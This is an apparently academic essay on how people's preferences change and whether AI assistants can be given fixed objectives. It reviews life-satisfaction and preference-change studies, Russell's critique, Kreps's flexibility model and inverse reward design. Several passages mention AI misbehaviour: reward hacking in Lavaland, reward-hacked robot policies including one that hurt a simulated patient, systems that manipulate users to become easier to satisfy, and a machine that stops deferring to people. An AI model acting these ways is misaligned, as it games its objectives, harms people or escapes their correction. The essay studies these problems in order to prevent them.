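*Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) compared 2,390 people's predictions with their later ratings, using three rounds of the MIDUS survey about nine years apart. Participants rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted what their rating would be in ten years. On average, satisfaction hardly changed, although younger people had expected it to rise and older people had expected it to fall. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people had either predicted accurately or expected too much change.

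Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the survey and reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that individuals can change a lot while the average stays stable. If one person's rating rises by two points and another's falls by two, the average is the same but both people have changed. When change was measured for each individual, people changed more than they had predicted, but only by about 0.15 of a point. Harris and Busseri's figures for individuals are less one-sided than their conclusion, since 36 per cent of people expected too little change, 26 per cent expected too much and 38 per cent were accurate.

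Counting every rise and fall as change has a drawback too. A person whose satisfaction is steady may answer 7 one day and 8 nine years later, which counts as a change of one point. But when she predicts her future rating, she has just given her present one and can simply repeat it. She will then seem to have underestimated how much she would change, although her satisfaction has stayed the same.

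*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 students for a year and another 203 for the four months around their graduation. It measured personality and values in both groups, and general knowledge in the second. On the whole, people changed more than they had predicted, by 0.72 standard deviations. They also remembered less change than had occurred, so the illusion reported in 2013 does not seem to come from memories that exaggerate past change.

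But the underestimate did not appear on one measure, a ten-question personality test, which was also the more reliable of the two personality tests. When other people took each test twice within two weeks, their scores correlated at 0.92 on the ten-question test and 0.80 on the five-question one. We would expect this pattern if part of the apparent illusion is noise.

They also found that students, on average, predicted more improvement than they later showed. Noise cannot explain this, because random errors largely cancel out in an average. Among students whose scores on the five-question test fell over the year, the average drop was 12 points out of 100, but they had predicted a rise of nearly 4. This optimism is relevant to traits such as conscientiousness, where most people agree on which direction is better, but less so to whether someone will lose interest in films and take up climbing.

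It might help to ask people about others instead of themselves. *Forever young* (2024) found the illusion in 4- to 11-year-olds when they answered questions about themselves, but not when they answered questions about other people. But adults can also misjudge how much people in general change. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90. Participants thought personality changed less than almost anything else on the list. In data from eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people, personality changed about as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more.

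### Thirteen weeks of everyday preferences

Personality and life satisfaction are fairly different from what a personal assistant needs to know. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected data on everyday preferences to get realistic rates of change for a test of how well AI models track changes in their users' preferences. Their 160 participants each completed seven surveys over 13 weeks, about two weeks apart, and gave 83,024 ratings in total.

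In each survey, participants rated 52 preferences on a seven-point scale. Some were concrete, such as how much they liked spicy food or crowds, and others concerned values, such as making sacrifices to help others. Participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those. In the next survey, they said whether the experience had taken place and rated those six preferences again.

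Li and colleagues counted an event as having changed someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. This is a large move, for instance from just below neutral to one step short of the top of the scale. They had complete ratings for 470 events that had taken place or were under way. By their definition, 17.5 per cent of these changed preferences, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13.2 to 21.9. They also report what happens with other cut-offs:

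| Smallest move that counts | Events that changed preferences | Average number of ratings that moved | Average size of those moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 | 1.57 points |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 | 2.60 points |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 | 3.64 points |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 | 4.45 points |

New experiences change people's preferences seven times in ten or once in fifteen, depending on what we count as a change. Li and colleagues chose a cut-off of three points to capture large changes, which is reasonable for their purpose, but the data give no reason to prefer it to the other cut-offs. It also largely determines the average change of 3.64 points, since changes under three points are excluded. An event counts only if no more than five of the six ratings changed, which probably makes the figure for the one-point cut-off too low.

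Some of these moves must be noise. Suppose no preference changed, but each of the six ratings independently had a one-in-eight chance of moving by three points or more because the participant was distracted or read the question differently. About 17 per cent of events would still meet the definition, nearly the same as the actual figure. But an average of about 2.2 ratings would move in those events, and the actual average was 2.61. Ratings therefore moved together more than this calculation predicts. That could be because one experience affects several related preferences, or because a few careless participants changed many answers at once.

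The study has no comparison group chosen to separate the effect of an event from noise. But some planned events did not take place, and the released data allow a comparison with these, which Li and colleagues left out of their estimate. If ratings changed just as often after a cancelled trip as after a completed one, the trip probably had little effect. The comparison would be imperfect, because whatever led someone to cancel might also have affected their preferences.

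The figure also applies to a narrow set of experiences. Participants had planned the events themselves and picked the preferences they thought might change, so the estimate provides little evidence about unplanned events, such as an illness, or about changes nobody expected. The second rating came only two weeks after the first, so a change in it may not have lasted. The later surveys kept asking about the same preferences, which should make it possible to check whether such changes lasted.

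The participants were also not typical. All but one of the 160 were known to be aged 18 to 39, 80 per cent were single, and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training. People who label data for a living may rate their own preferences more consistently or more mechanically than most people do. Their age probably matters more. Quoidbach and colleagues found in 2013 that older people reported less change in their preferences over the previous decade, so the rate for a 60-year-old could well be lower.

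The participants also forecast their own ratings. In the first survey they predicted how they would rate each of the 52 preferences in all six later surveys, and they made new forecasts as the study went on. From the third survey, they could explain any rating that differed from a forecast by at least two points. Li and colleagues do not report how accurate the forecasts were, but they point out that the data allow a direct test of projection bias, which would make people's forecasts change less over time than their later ratings. Noise would have the same effect, because it adds variation to the ratings but not to the forecasts. A fairer test would compare the average forecast of everyone who had a similar experience with their average rating afterwards. Random errors would mostly cancel out, and if the ratings still changed more than people had forecast, projection bias would be a much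 more likely explanation.

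## Does it follow that no fixed objective can be specified?

Maya may come to want things that she cannot foresee today, and if she is like most people, she will underestimate how far her tastes will move. This seems to show that nobody can write down a fixed objective for the assistant that serves her. The argument has five steps:

1. Some experiences change what a person wants, or teach her what she likes, in ways she does not foresee.
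2. An objective written today can contain only what its author foresees today.
3. The objective will therefore omit some of the things the person later wants, or give them the wrong value.
4. A machine with a fixed objective keeps pursuing it, whatever the person has come to want in the meantime.
5. Such a machine will therefore sooner or later work against the person it should be serving.

Step 1 holds if people often predict their tastes badly, and there is good evidence that they do. It does not depend on Paul's claim that some experiences are unknowable in advance. Steps 2 and 4 are easier to challenge.

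### Russell's case

Russell makes the best-known case against fixed objectives in *Human Compatible*, but his argument is slightly different. His "standard model" is the practice of building machines that optimise an objective supplied from outside. The practice extends well beyond AI. For example, control engineers minimise a cost function, and statisticians minimise an expected loss. Russell thinks it works only if the objective is sure to be complete and correct, or if people can easily reset the machine, and that neither condition will hold as AI becomes more powerful. He traces the warning to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who published it in 1960 after seeing a program learn to play draughts far better than its programmer.

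This argument holds even if no one's preferences change. Russell compares the problem to stories in which someone is granted three wishes and always uses the third to undo the first two. The wisher's tastes don't change, but he left something out of his wishes. Later in the book, Russell discusses changing preferences as a complication and distinguishes preference update from preference change, which correspond closely to what we have called taste discovery and taste change.

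Russell thinks that updates cause no particular trouble for his approach. In his example, Alice is about to leave school and has to choose between becoming a librarian and a coal miner. She doesn't know how she would feel about coal dust or book dust, how to make the best of either career, or how long the local mine will stay open. Russell asks us to imagine that she could watch two films, each showing one of her possible future lives in full. In many cases she would clearly prefer one of them, and he holds that this preference is already a fact about her. If so, a correct objective for Alice exists today, even though she cannot write it down.

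Russell's own proposal also contains a fixed objective. His later chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the proposal, saying that the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible. This objective refers to people's preferences without listing them, so it can stay fixed while the machine learns and changes its estimate of what they are. In the same way, a man can leave his house to "my eldest grandchild" before he has any grandchildren.

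So step 2 is false as it stands, because an objective can refer to things its author does not foresee. The step does hold for an objective that lists outcomes and gives each one a value, which is what designers usually produce when they write a reward function.

Step 4 is true, but how much it matters depends on how long the objective stays in force. If Maya gives the assistant a goal for Friday evening and a new one on Saturday, a mistake spoils one evening. A fixed objective is dangerous when the machine runs for a long time without review, takes actions that are hard to undo, or is capable enough to prevent a reset.

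### Incomplete, out of date, or contested

A fixed objective can fail Maya in three ways, and the five steps do not support all of them equally well.

A fixed objective may be incomplete. Suppose Maya lists films, concerts and dinners with a value for each, but leaves out climbing. If the program treats anything missing as worth zero, it will never suggest climbing. The omission is a mistake from the first day, even if her tastes never change, and more information about her would correct it.

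A specified objective may also go out of date. Maya might rate every activity correctly in spring, including climbing, and then come to like climbing more through months of practice. Her ratings would be inaccurate by autumn, however carefully she had made them, but she could revise them.

Finally, there may be no single right objective. Paul's child-free woman could predict her future tastes perfectly and still not know whether to go by those or her current ones. If Maya's spring and autumn tastes conflict in the same way, a plan for the whole year has to be judged by her spring tastes, her autumn tastes, or some mixture, and more data will not settle which.

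The five steps give good reason to expect the first two problems, which are both failures of knowledge. The third follows only if we also assume that neither the earlier nor the later Maya has the better claim to decide.

### Putting experience into the state

A modeller could defeat all three charges by extending the earlier move of adding "has climbed before" to the description of Maya's situation, so that it includes everything she has ever done. A single reward function could then give an evening at the wall a value of −1 for a nervous beginner and 5 for someone with six months of practice. As Maya gained experience, the description of her situation would change, but the function would stay the same.

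Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove that a fixed objective can always be specified mathematically, even when preferences change. Their model lets the person's reward function change over time, and they convert it into an ordinary Markov decision process whose reward function is fixed. The new state records the whole history so far, including the person's tastes at every step. The reward is zero until the last step, when the machine receives a single number rating the entire history. A policy is best in the converted problem exactly when it is best in the original.

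Economists had made a similar argument decades earlier. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes"), Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that nobody argues about tastes because, like the Rocky Mountains, they will be there next year and are the same for everyone. People usually take the saying to mean that tastes differ and argument is useless. On Stigler and Becker's reading, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes when behaviour changes.

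Their explanation of acquired tastes is that people do not want goods for their own sake. They want things that they produce themselves from goods, time and skill. A music lover wants appreciation, *M*. How much she gets in period *j* depends on the time *t* she spends listening and on her skill *S*, which in turn depends on her past listening and her education *E*:

$$M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \ldots, E_j)$$

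A music listener's utility depends on appreciation and on everything else she consumes, and this function never changes. But the more she has listened, the more appreciation she gets from an hour of music. The same amount of appreciation then takes less time, so she consumes more of it.

We can describe Maya in the same way. Suppose her first evening at the climbing wall gives her 1 unit of enjoyment, and each session she has already done adds half a unit. The cinema always gives 3. Her fifth climbing session is as good as a film, and her ninth gives her 5, so a unit of enjoyment that first took her a whole evening now takes a fifth of one. If she climbed every time, her total enjoyment would equal the cinema's after nine evenings. If Maya knew all this and had at least ten free evenings, she would start at once, although the first four would be worse than a film.

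Harmful addictions have the opposite effect. Each use of heroin reduces the euphoria that later doses can produce. If the user is unwilling to give up much euphoria as it becomes harder to produce, she takes more and more of the drug while getting less and less euphoria from it.

Stigler and Becker accepted that no direct proof of stable tastes was possible and wanted economists to judge the assumption by its results. For example, it implies that people should take to music more strongly when young, because they have more years left to use the skill. They thought economists had mostly used "unstable tastes" as a convenient explanation when their analysis failed. A commentary in Mises Daily objects that they rule out changes of taste by definition, relabelling each one as a change in "consumption capital", their term for skills like the music lover's. That is a fair description. It does little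 to weaken a theory meant to predict behaviour, but it matters more if we want to use the theory to tell a machine what to do.

### What the reply leaves unsolved

Somebody still has to know the function. If Maya chooses between the cinema and the wall on twenty evenings, there are more than a million possible histories, and a complete function needs a value for each. In practice a designer would use a rule, such as half a unit per session. Stigler and Becker's music lover knows how her listening will affect her skill, but Maya cannot supply such a rule for climbing. The assistant cannot infer it from her choices either, because it has none from after her first climb. Records of other beginners would help, so this is a practical difficulty and may shrink as data accumulate.

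The other difficulty would remain even if the data were perfect. Suppose that in spring Maya thinks an evening of shopping channels is worth 0. If the assistant kept steering her towards them, by autumn she would value such an evening at 6, twice as much as a film. The fixed function needs one number for that autumn evening. If the designer enters 6, the assistant gains by changing Maya into someone who loves shopping channels. If the designer enters 0, the assistant will work against what Maya wants in the autumn. Including Maya's history in the state gives the designer a separate entry for that evening, but doesn't determine which number to put there.

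Carroll and colleagues read this reply in two ways. On the first reading, each moment is judged by the person's tastes at that moment, which means entering 6. They object that a system built this way may do better by influencing people to become easier to satisfy. Russell makes a similar complaint about social media, where an algorithm that maximises clicks can get more of them by making its users more predictable. On the second reading, the reply leaves open whose tastes should count, so it does not answer the question. The proof has the same gap, since it starts from a score for every whole history, and whoever sets the scores has already decided between the earlier and later Maya.

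Stigler and Becker conclude that someone who takes heroin after accurately anticipating its bad effects is better off than she would be if someone had stopped her. This conclusion depends on the assumption that one utility function represents her preferences both before and after she becomes addicted, which many people would deny. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has one true reward function across all her changes.

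The reply therefore shows that a fixed function could exist. But the designer cannot yet fill it in, and some of its entries could not be determined by any evidence about Maya.

### Paying to keep options open

Economists have also asked what a person should do today if she knows that her future tastes are uncertain. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who first choose a set of options and later pick one from it. For example, you might choose a menu now and order dinner from it several months later. If you knew you would want fish, adding steak to the menu would gain you nothing. If you prefer a menu with both to one with only fish or only steak, you must think you might want either.

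Kreps showed that, under mild conditions, such a person chooses as if she were adding up her best option in each of several possible future states of mind:

$$V(x) = \sum_{s} \max_{b \in x} U(b, s)$$

Here *x* is the menu, *b* is an option on it, and each *s* is a set of tastes she might turn out to have. *U*(*b*, *s*) is the value of *b* under those tastes, already multiplied by how likely she is to have them.

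Suppose Maya is about to buy a pass for next year. She is equally likely to come to value the cinema at 10 and climbing at 0, or the reverse. A flexible pass covers both but costs 1 more than a pass for only one.

| Pass | If she comes to love the cinema | If she comes to love climbing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema only | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Climbing only | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Either, for 1 more | 9 | 9 | 9 |

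The flexible pass is the best choice, and with even odds it would remain so at any extra cost under 5. At a cost of 1, it beats both single passes as long as the chance that she comes to love climbing is between 10 and 90 per cent.

If Maya has never thought of climbing, she sees only a future in which she loves the cinema, so she values the cinema pass at 10 and the flexible pass at 9. The objective she writes down gives no value to flexibility, and an assistant that follows it will choose the cinema pass. If she is in fact equally likely to come to love climbing or the cinema, that choice leaves her 4 worse off on average. Even if she has thought of climbing, projection bias could lead her to the same mistake by making her put her chance of coming to love it below 10 per cent.

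The calculation also assumes that Maya finds out what she likes before she chooses how to spend her evenings. In real life she has to try climbing to find out whether she likes it. If she goes to the cinema every week out of habit, the flexible pass is worth only 4 to her, less than the cinema pass.

### Preparing for something nobody has thought of

In 1992 Kreps suggested that his model could also describe unforeseen contingencies, which are events that someone cannot list in advance, although she knows her list is incomplete. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) developed this idea. Someone in this position needs to foresee only how well off she might be, not what will happen. Maya could think, "Something may come along that I like far more than films", and buy a pass that covers many activities without knowing which one she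 will use.

This is a promising way round step 2, because it assigns value to flexibility without requiring a description of what the flexibility is for. One important limit is that the list of available options is still an input to the model. Maya need not know why she might want to climb, but climbing has to be on that list.

It is also unclear whether anyone reasons this way. Dekel and colleagues prove that a person whose choices meet certain conditions behaves as if she had a coherent set of possible future tastes in mind, but they leave open whether she actually foresees them. If Maya can describe how her tastes might turn out, she can put that into an objective. If she only behaves as if she could, the assistant would have to infer her possible future tastes from the menus she chooses.

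That inference is difficult. In Kreps's original model, many different sets of future tastes can explain the same choices. Dekel and colleagues solved this by adding lotteries to the menus, such as an even chance of fish or steak. Choices among these menus identify essentially one set of future tastes, provided that each taste obeys the usual rules of expected utility. But Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that existing models of this kind cannot separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about which tastes she will have. Suppose Maya thought she had a one-in-four chance of coming to value climbing at 20 and a three-in-four chance of coming to value the cinema at about 6.7. Each single pass would again be worth 5, and the flexible one 9. The assistant could not tell from her choice of pass whether she expects a larger chance of liking climbing or a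 smaller chance of loving it. Sadowski proposes observing how her choices of menu vary with the information she has.

More options are not always better, either. Dekel and colleagues allow for people who prefer a smaller menu because they expect to be tempted, because a commitment gives them a strategic advantage, or because a long menu is hard to think about. For example, someone trying to play fewer video games may want an evening plan that leaves them out.

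### What a designer can fix in advance

A designer cannot expect to list everything Maya will value for the rest of her life, but can still specify how the assistant learns. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell suggested that a machine could form a general picture of human preferences from sources such as novels, then refine it for each person it deals with. An assistant that did this might learn, for example, that three in ten people like Maya come to prefer climbing. The flexible pass would then be worth 9 and the cinema pass 7, so the assistant could recommend the flexible pass even if Maya had never thought of climbing.

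She can also decide how uncertain the assistant should be at the start. Under Bayesian inference, a possibility initially given zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. The assistant should therefore give some probability to Maya's liking almost anything she has not tried, and to her tastes changing. If it considered only the two film-loving reward functions from earlier, both of which assume fixed tastes, ten early films on ten first evenings would make it more than 99.99 per cent sure of the first function. It would then have little reason to ask Maya anything, and would be slow to notice if her tastes changed.

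A review of *Human Compatible* on the website TurnTrout raises a related worry about Russell's approach. A machine that defers to people because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it thinks it has learned all it can from their behaviour. If preferences keep changing, there is always more to learn, which reduces the worry, but a machine that could predict the changes better than we can would again have no need to ask. The review also points out that the approach needs many parts to be right, including a model of the mistakes people make. A designer still has to specify any fixed learning procedure, and it can be wrong in the same way as a fixed list of values.

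Rules that keep options open are easier to write. The assistant could book a single film without asking, but check with Maya before buying a pass that ties up her evenings for a year. At the prices above, it could suggest the flexible pass whenever it estimates a 10 to 90 per cent chance that she will come to prefer climbing. Such rules would need an exception for commitments. If Maya has asked the assistant to keep video games out of her evenings, it should not leave some evenings free for them in case she changes her mind.

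## What can inverse reward design infer from an objective written down earlier?

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) treats a written goal, or proxy reward, as evidence about the true reward, and takes account of the setting for which the designer wrote it. If Maya wrote a goal for her assistant a year ago, the assistant could use this method to learn from the goal without following it to the letter or ignoring it because it is old.

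"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects lawns and dirt paths, and writes a reward function for those. Then Rob comes to a field of lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her function gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive in. But Rob could reason that Alice only tested her function where there was no lava. A function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so Rob can't rule out that she meant that one.

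People interpret each other in a similar way. If someone tells you that some of the apples are red, you conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

Misleading proxies remain a problem when language models write the reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared programs in which a language model writes a reward function, receives feedback on what a simulated robot learned from it, and revises it. In tests with humanoid robots, nine of 67 learned policies earned at least 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, but two human raters judged all nine unnatural. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

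### From the written goal to the true reward

The key assumption of inverse reward design is that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour, judged by their true reward, in the setting they have in mind. The paper calls this setting the training environment.

In the model, a reward function is a list of weights *w*, one for each feature of what happens. Maya's features could be the numbers of evenings she spends at the cinema, at concerts and at the climbing wall, and each weight is then the value of one such evening. A proxy $\tilde w$ leads to some behaviour in the training environment $\tilde M$, and $\tilde\phi$ stands for the average features of that behaviour. The probability that a designer with true weights $w^*$ writes this proxy is

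$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}$$

This is the Boltzmann model again, except that the choice is now a choice of what to write. The exponent contains the true value of the behaviour that the proxy produces, and β measures how good the designer is at writing proxies. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that any candidate *w* is the true reward:

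$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_v)\,dv$$

*P*(*w*) is the candidate's probability before anyone reads the goal. The integral runs over every proxy *v* the designer could have written, and $\phi_v$ describes the behaviour that *v* would have produced.

Suppose that when Maya wrote her goal, the assistant could choose only between the cinema and concerts. She could have written a goal that sends her to the cinema or one that sends her to concerts, and she wrote the one for the cinema. The table gives the results for four candidate true rewards that start out equally likely, with β = 1.

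| Cinema | Concert | Climbing | Before | Chance she would write this goal | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +10 | 25% | 95% | 48% |
| 3 | 0 | −6 | 25% | 95% | 48% |
| 0 | 3 | +10 | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| 0 | 3 | −6 | 25% | 5% | 2% |

From Maya's goal, the assistant can be 95 per cent sure that she prefers the cinema to concerts. Its odds on climbing don't change, because the wall was not an option and so its value could not affect what either goal would have made the assistant do. A program that took the goal literally would have treated the missing weight on climbing as zero.

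The conclusion changes if the wall was an option from the start. Suppose Maya could have written a goal that sent her climbing but wrote the cinema one instead. If she valued climbing at +10, the probability that she would write the cinema goal falls from 50 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. This calculation assumes that she knew, at least implicitly, what climbing was worth to her. If she left it out because she had never tried it, the assistant has mistaken inexperience for dislike. Inverse reward design therefore protects Maya from her omissions only when the option was missing from both the setting and the goal.

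### Why the formula is hard to compute

In the table, $\tilde Z$ was the sum of two terms, because Maya had only two goals to choose from. A real designer could write any of an enormous number of proxies. To compute each term, a program has to solve a planning problem to find the behaviour that the proxy would produce. With 20 features and ten possible weights for each, there would be 10<sup>20</sup> planning problems. The program also has to compare all the candidate true rewards with one another, which puts one impractical sum inside another and makes the problem what statisticians call doubly intractable.

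Without $\tilde Z$, the program would favour reward functions that assign a high value to everything. Suppose a candidate reward function adds 10 to the value of every evening, whatever Maya does. This multiplies the numerator by about 22,000, although it gives her no more reason to write one goal than another. Dividing by $\tilde Z$ cancels that factor, because the value of every alternative goal rises by the same amount.

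Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The simpler one samples a limited number of proxies, solves the planning problem for each and adds up the results. They found that including the candidate *w* itself among the sampled proxies helped.

The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with one over possible courses of action, which turns the task into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The program computes the behaviour that the proxy would produce in the training environment, then infers a reward function as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The more reliable the designer is assumed to be, the larger β is. This works because, under the key assumption, a proxy only conveys which behaviour is good in the training environment.

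### Lavaland

To test the method, they built Lavaland, a grid on which a simulated robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps also contained 5 per cent lava. The measure was how often the robot touched lava. There were four conditions:

| Condition | Why a literal robot may enter the lava |
|---|---|
| Side effects | The robot can recognise lava, but no training map had any, so the proxy's weight on it is arbitrary |
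| Reward hacking | The robot has two sensors that agree in training, but in the tests lava looks like grass to one and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | No feature marks lava. The robot sees 50 numbers for each cell, and the designer fits a reward to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain |
| Classifier | A program labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, so it has to give lava one of the wrong labels |

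The robot also needed a way to act on its uncertainty. It drew a sample of reward functions $w_i$ from the posterior and chose the route ξ with the best worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top\phi(\xi)$$

If the agent had maximised the average value instead, its uncertainty would have made no difference, because the best route on average is also the best route under the average reward function. In practice, taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it over the whole route, because the sample then needed only one reward function that gave lava a low reward, rather than one that did so for every kind of terrain at once.

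In the first two conditions, the robots using inverse reward design entered the lava much less often than the robot that took the proxy literally. Results with raw observations were similar. The classifier condition was harder for every method, partly because the classifier had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava cell on a map "target".

This is good evidence that a robot can notice when its instructions don't cover a situation. But the only unfamiliar terrain in Lavaland was deadly, so avoiding everything new was always the right choice. The designers were also simulated, and the model treated their mistakes as random, whereas people writing goals probably tend to leave out the same kinds of things.

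### Asking questions and writing several goals

A finished proxy reward function shows which behaviour the designer likes best in training, but very little about how she ranks the rest. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys flights. Alice wants a low price, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her reward function until the program picks the right flight, a $7 daytime nonstop. The program never wrongly picked an overnight flight while she was making these adjustments, so she forgets to penalise overnight flights, and the program buys one the next time.

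Their method asks Alice to choose between reward functions, including ones that lead to second-rate flights. In one question, both functions ignore stops, but one leads to an $8 daytime flight and the other to a $6 overnight flight. She would prefer the $7 nonstop to either, but her answer shows that she would pay $2 more to avoid flying overnight. After each answer, the program updates its estimate by inverse reward design and looks for the question likely to improve that estimate most.

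They tested this on choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on finding a way around a grid. With randomly chosen questions, as few as five answers to short questions led to better behaviour in new settings than full inverse reward design. Choosing informative questions instead improved the results substantially. However, a program simulated all the answers using the same model of human error that the inference assumed, so the results probably overstate how well the method works. The method also cannot find the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. For example, if the assistant's only options are the cinema and concerts, no question about them will reveal what Maya thinks of climbing.

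Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, made the designer's job easier by letting her write a separate proxy for each setting. Maya could write one goal for weeknights and another for holidays, without looking for numbers that suit both. The program multiplies the evidence together:

$$P(w \mid \text{all } N \text{ goals}) \propto P(\tilde w_1 \mid w, \tilde M_1) \times \cdots \times P(\tilde w_N \mid w, \tilde M_N) \times P(w)$$

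This time, people took part, 30 in a study with grids and 60 in one with a simulated robot arm. On average, writing a separate reward function for each setting took them 51.4 per cent less time than writing one for all the settings. In new settings, the separate functions also led to 69.8 per cent less regret, which is the gap between the behaviour's true value and the best possible. The benefit was smaller over a wider range of grid problems, at 25.7 per cent less time and 43.6 per cent less regret. It was clearest when each setting contained some but not all of the relevant features.

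Ratner and colleagues showed participants the behaviour they were supposed to produce, so that everyone had the same target. The studies therefore show that people can express a known goal more easily in pieces, but they do not test whether people know their goals.

Designers also revise their proxies when something goes wrong. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) treats each revision as further evidence and has the program propose test settings in which a revision would be most informative. Fourteen robotics experts used the method to write reward functions for a simulated car changing lanes. The resulting cars committed fewer violations, such as collisions, than when the program proposed random settings or the most crowded ones. If a designer adds a feature later, the program redoes the inference from all the earlier proxies with the new feature included. If Maya added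 climbing to her list, her old goals would still count as evidence about films and concerts.

### Putting a date on the goal

These methods handle situations the designer did not foresee, but they all assume that the true reward is fixed. If Maya rewrites her goal because she has come to enjoy climbing, a program built on any of them will treat the new version as a better description of what she wanted all along. But a reward function can become outdated as well as be exploited, as *Controllable AI* (2026) points out about learned ones. Carroll and colleagues observe that if we ran the same learning method on one person twice, 80 years apart, we should expect two different reward functions.

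We found no published version of inverse reward design for a designer whose wants change, but we searched only one preprint archive. The closest work we found relaxes the assumption that wants are fixed, but only for observed behaviour, not for written goals. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) models people who are still learning while they demonstrate a task, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses how well an algorithm can track a reward that occasionally jumps.

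It is still possible to work out from the formulas what a date would change. The derivation that follows is our own, and as far as we know nobody has tested it. Let $w_0$ be Maya's true weights on the day she wrote the goal, and $w_T$ her true weights on the day the assistant uses it. She wrote the goal to suit $w_0$, so the original calculation still holds, but its result is a probability for $w_0$. If the goal has no bearing on $w_T$ except through $w_0$, then

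$$P(w_T \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) = \int P(w_T \mid w_0)\; P(w_0 \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\; dw_0$$

The first factor is a model of change, which gives the probability of each later set of tastes given the earlier set. The second is ordinary inverse reward design. If tastes never change, the formula reduces to the original one. The assistant learns nothing about later tastes from the goal if they are unrelated to the earlier ones.

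Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that Maya's preference between the cinema and concerts reverses. On the day she wrote the goal, the assistant was 95 per cent sure from reading it that she preferred the cinema. A year later, the assistant should be 86 per cent sure that she prefers the cinema, and after five years only 65 per cent.

The date matters even more when there are several goals. Suppose Maya's first goal sends her to the cinema over climbing, and a second one, a year later, sends her climbing instead. If she values the activity she prefers 3 units more than the other, the product formula weighs the two goals equally and leaves the odds at 50:50. If the assistant first allows for the same 10 per cent chance that her preference has reversed since the old goal, and then adds the new one, it becomes 76 per cent sure that she now prefers climbing.

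The same correction would apply to many kinds of evidence besides written goals. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) combines evidence such as proxies, demonstrations and switching a robot off by multiplying the probabilities, assuming that each piece is independent of the others given one reward. If each piece were dated, it would instead be evidence about the person's reward at the time.

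Methods that treat answers as hard constraints would have more trouble. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose asking a designer to compare outcomes and discarding every set of weights that contradicts an answer. This needs few questions and guarantees that the answers never conflict. But if Maya says in spring that she prefers the cinema, the method discards every reward function that ranks climbing higher, and no later answer can bring them back. Repeating a question is the simplest way to find out whether the answer has changed, but their method never does this, which Shi and Knox count as an advantage.

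The dated formula has two weaknesses. First, it needs a model of change from another source, because a single goal contains no information about how fast its author's tastes change. Second, it assumes that the goal is linked to Maya's later tastes only through her earlier ones. But an assistant that has followed the goal for a year has taken her to the cinema every week, which may have changed what she likes. To account for this, the model of change would have to include the assistant's actions.

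### When caution rules out anything new

Maya's original goal gives the assistant no information about climbing, whether or not the goal is dated. The assistant can only estimate how she would value climbing from its prior beliefs and its model of how her preferences change. Suppose these make it equally likely that she would come to value an evening's climbing at +10 or at −6. The assistant has a free evening to fill, and leaving it empty is worth 0.

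| Planner | Value of a climbing trial | Value of an empty evening | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | +2 | 0 | Offer a trial |
| Worst case | −6 | 0 | Leave the evening empty |

A trial can make sense even when the alternative is good. If the cinema is worth 3, climbing is the worse choice for a single evening. But suppose Maya has two free evenings and one session is enough to show whether she loves or hates climbing. If she loves it, she goes again, for a total of 20. If she hates it, she sees a film on the second evening, for a total of −3. The average is 8.5, compared with 6 for two films, and the advantage grows with each extra evening.

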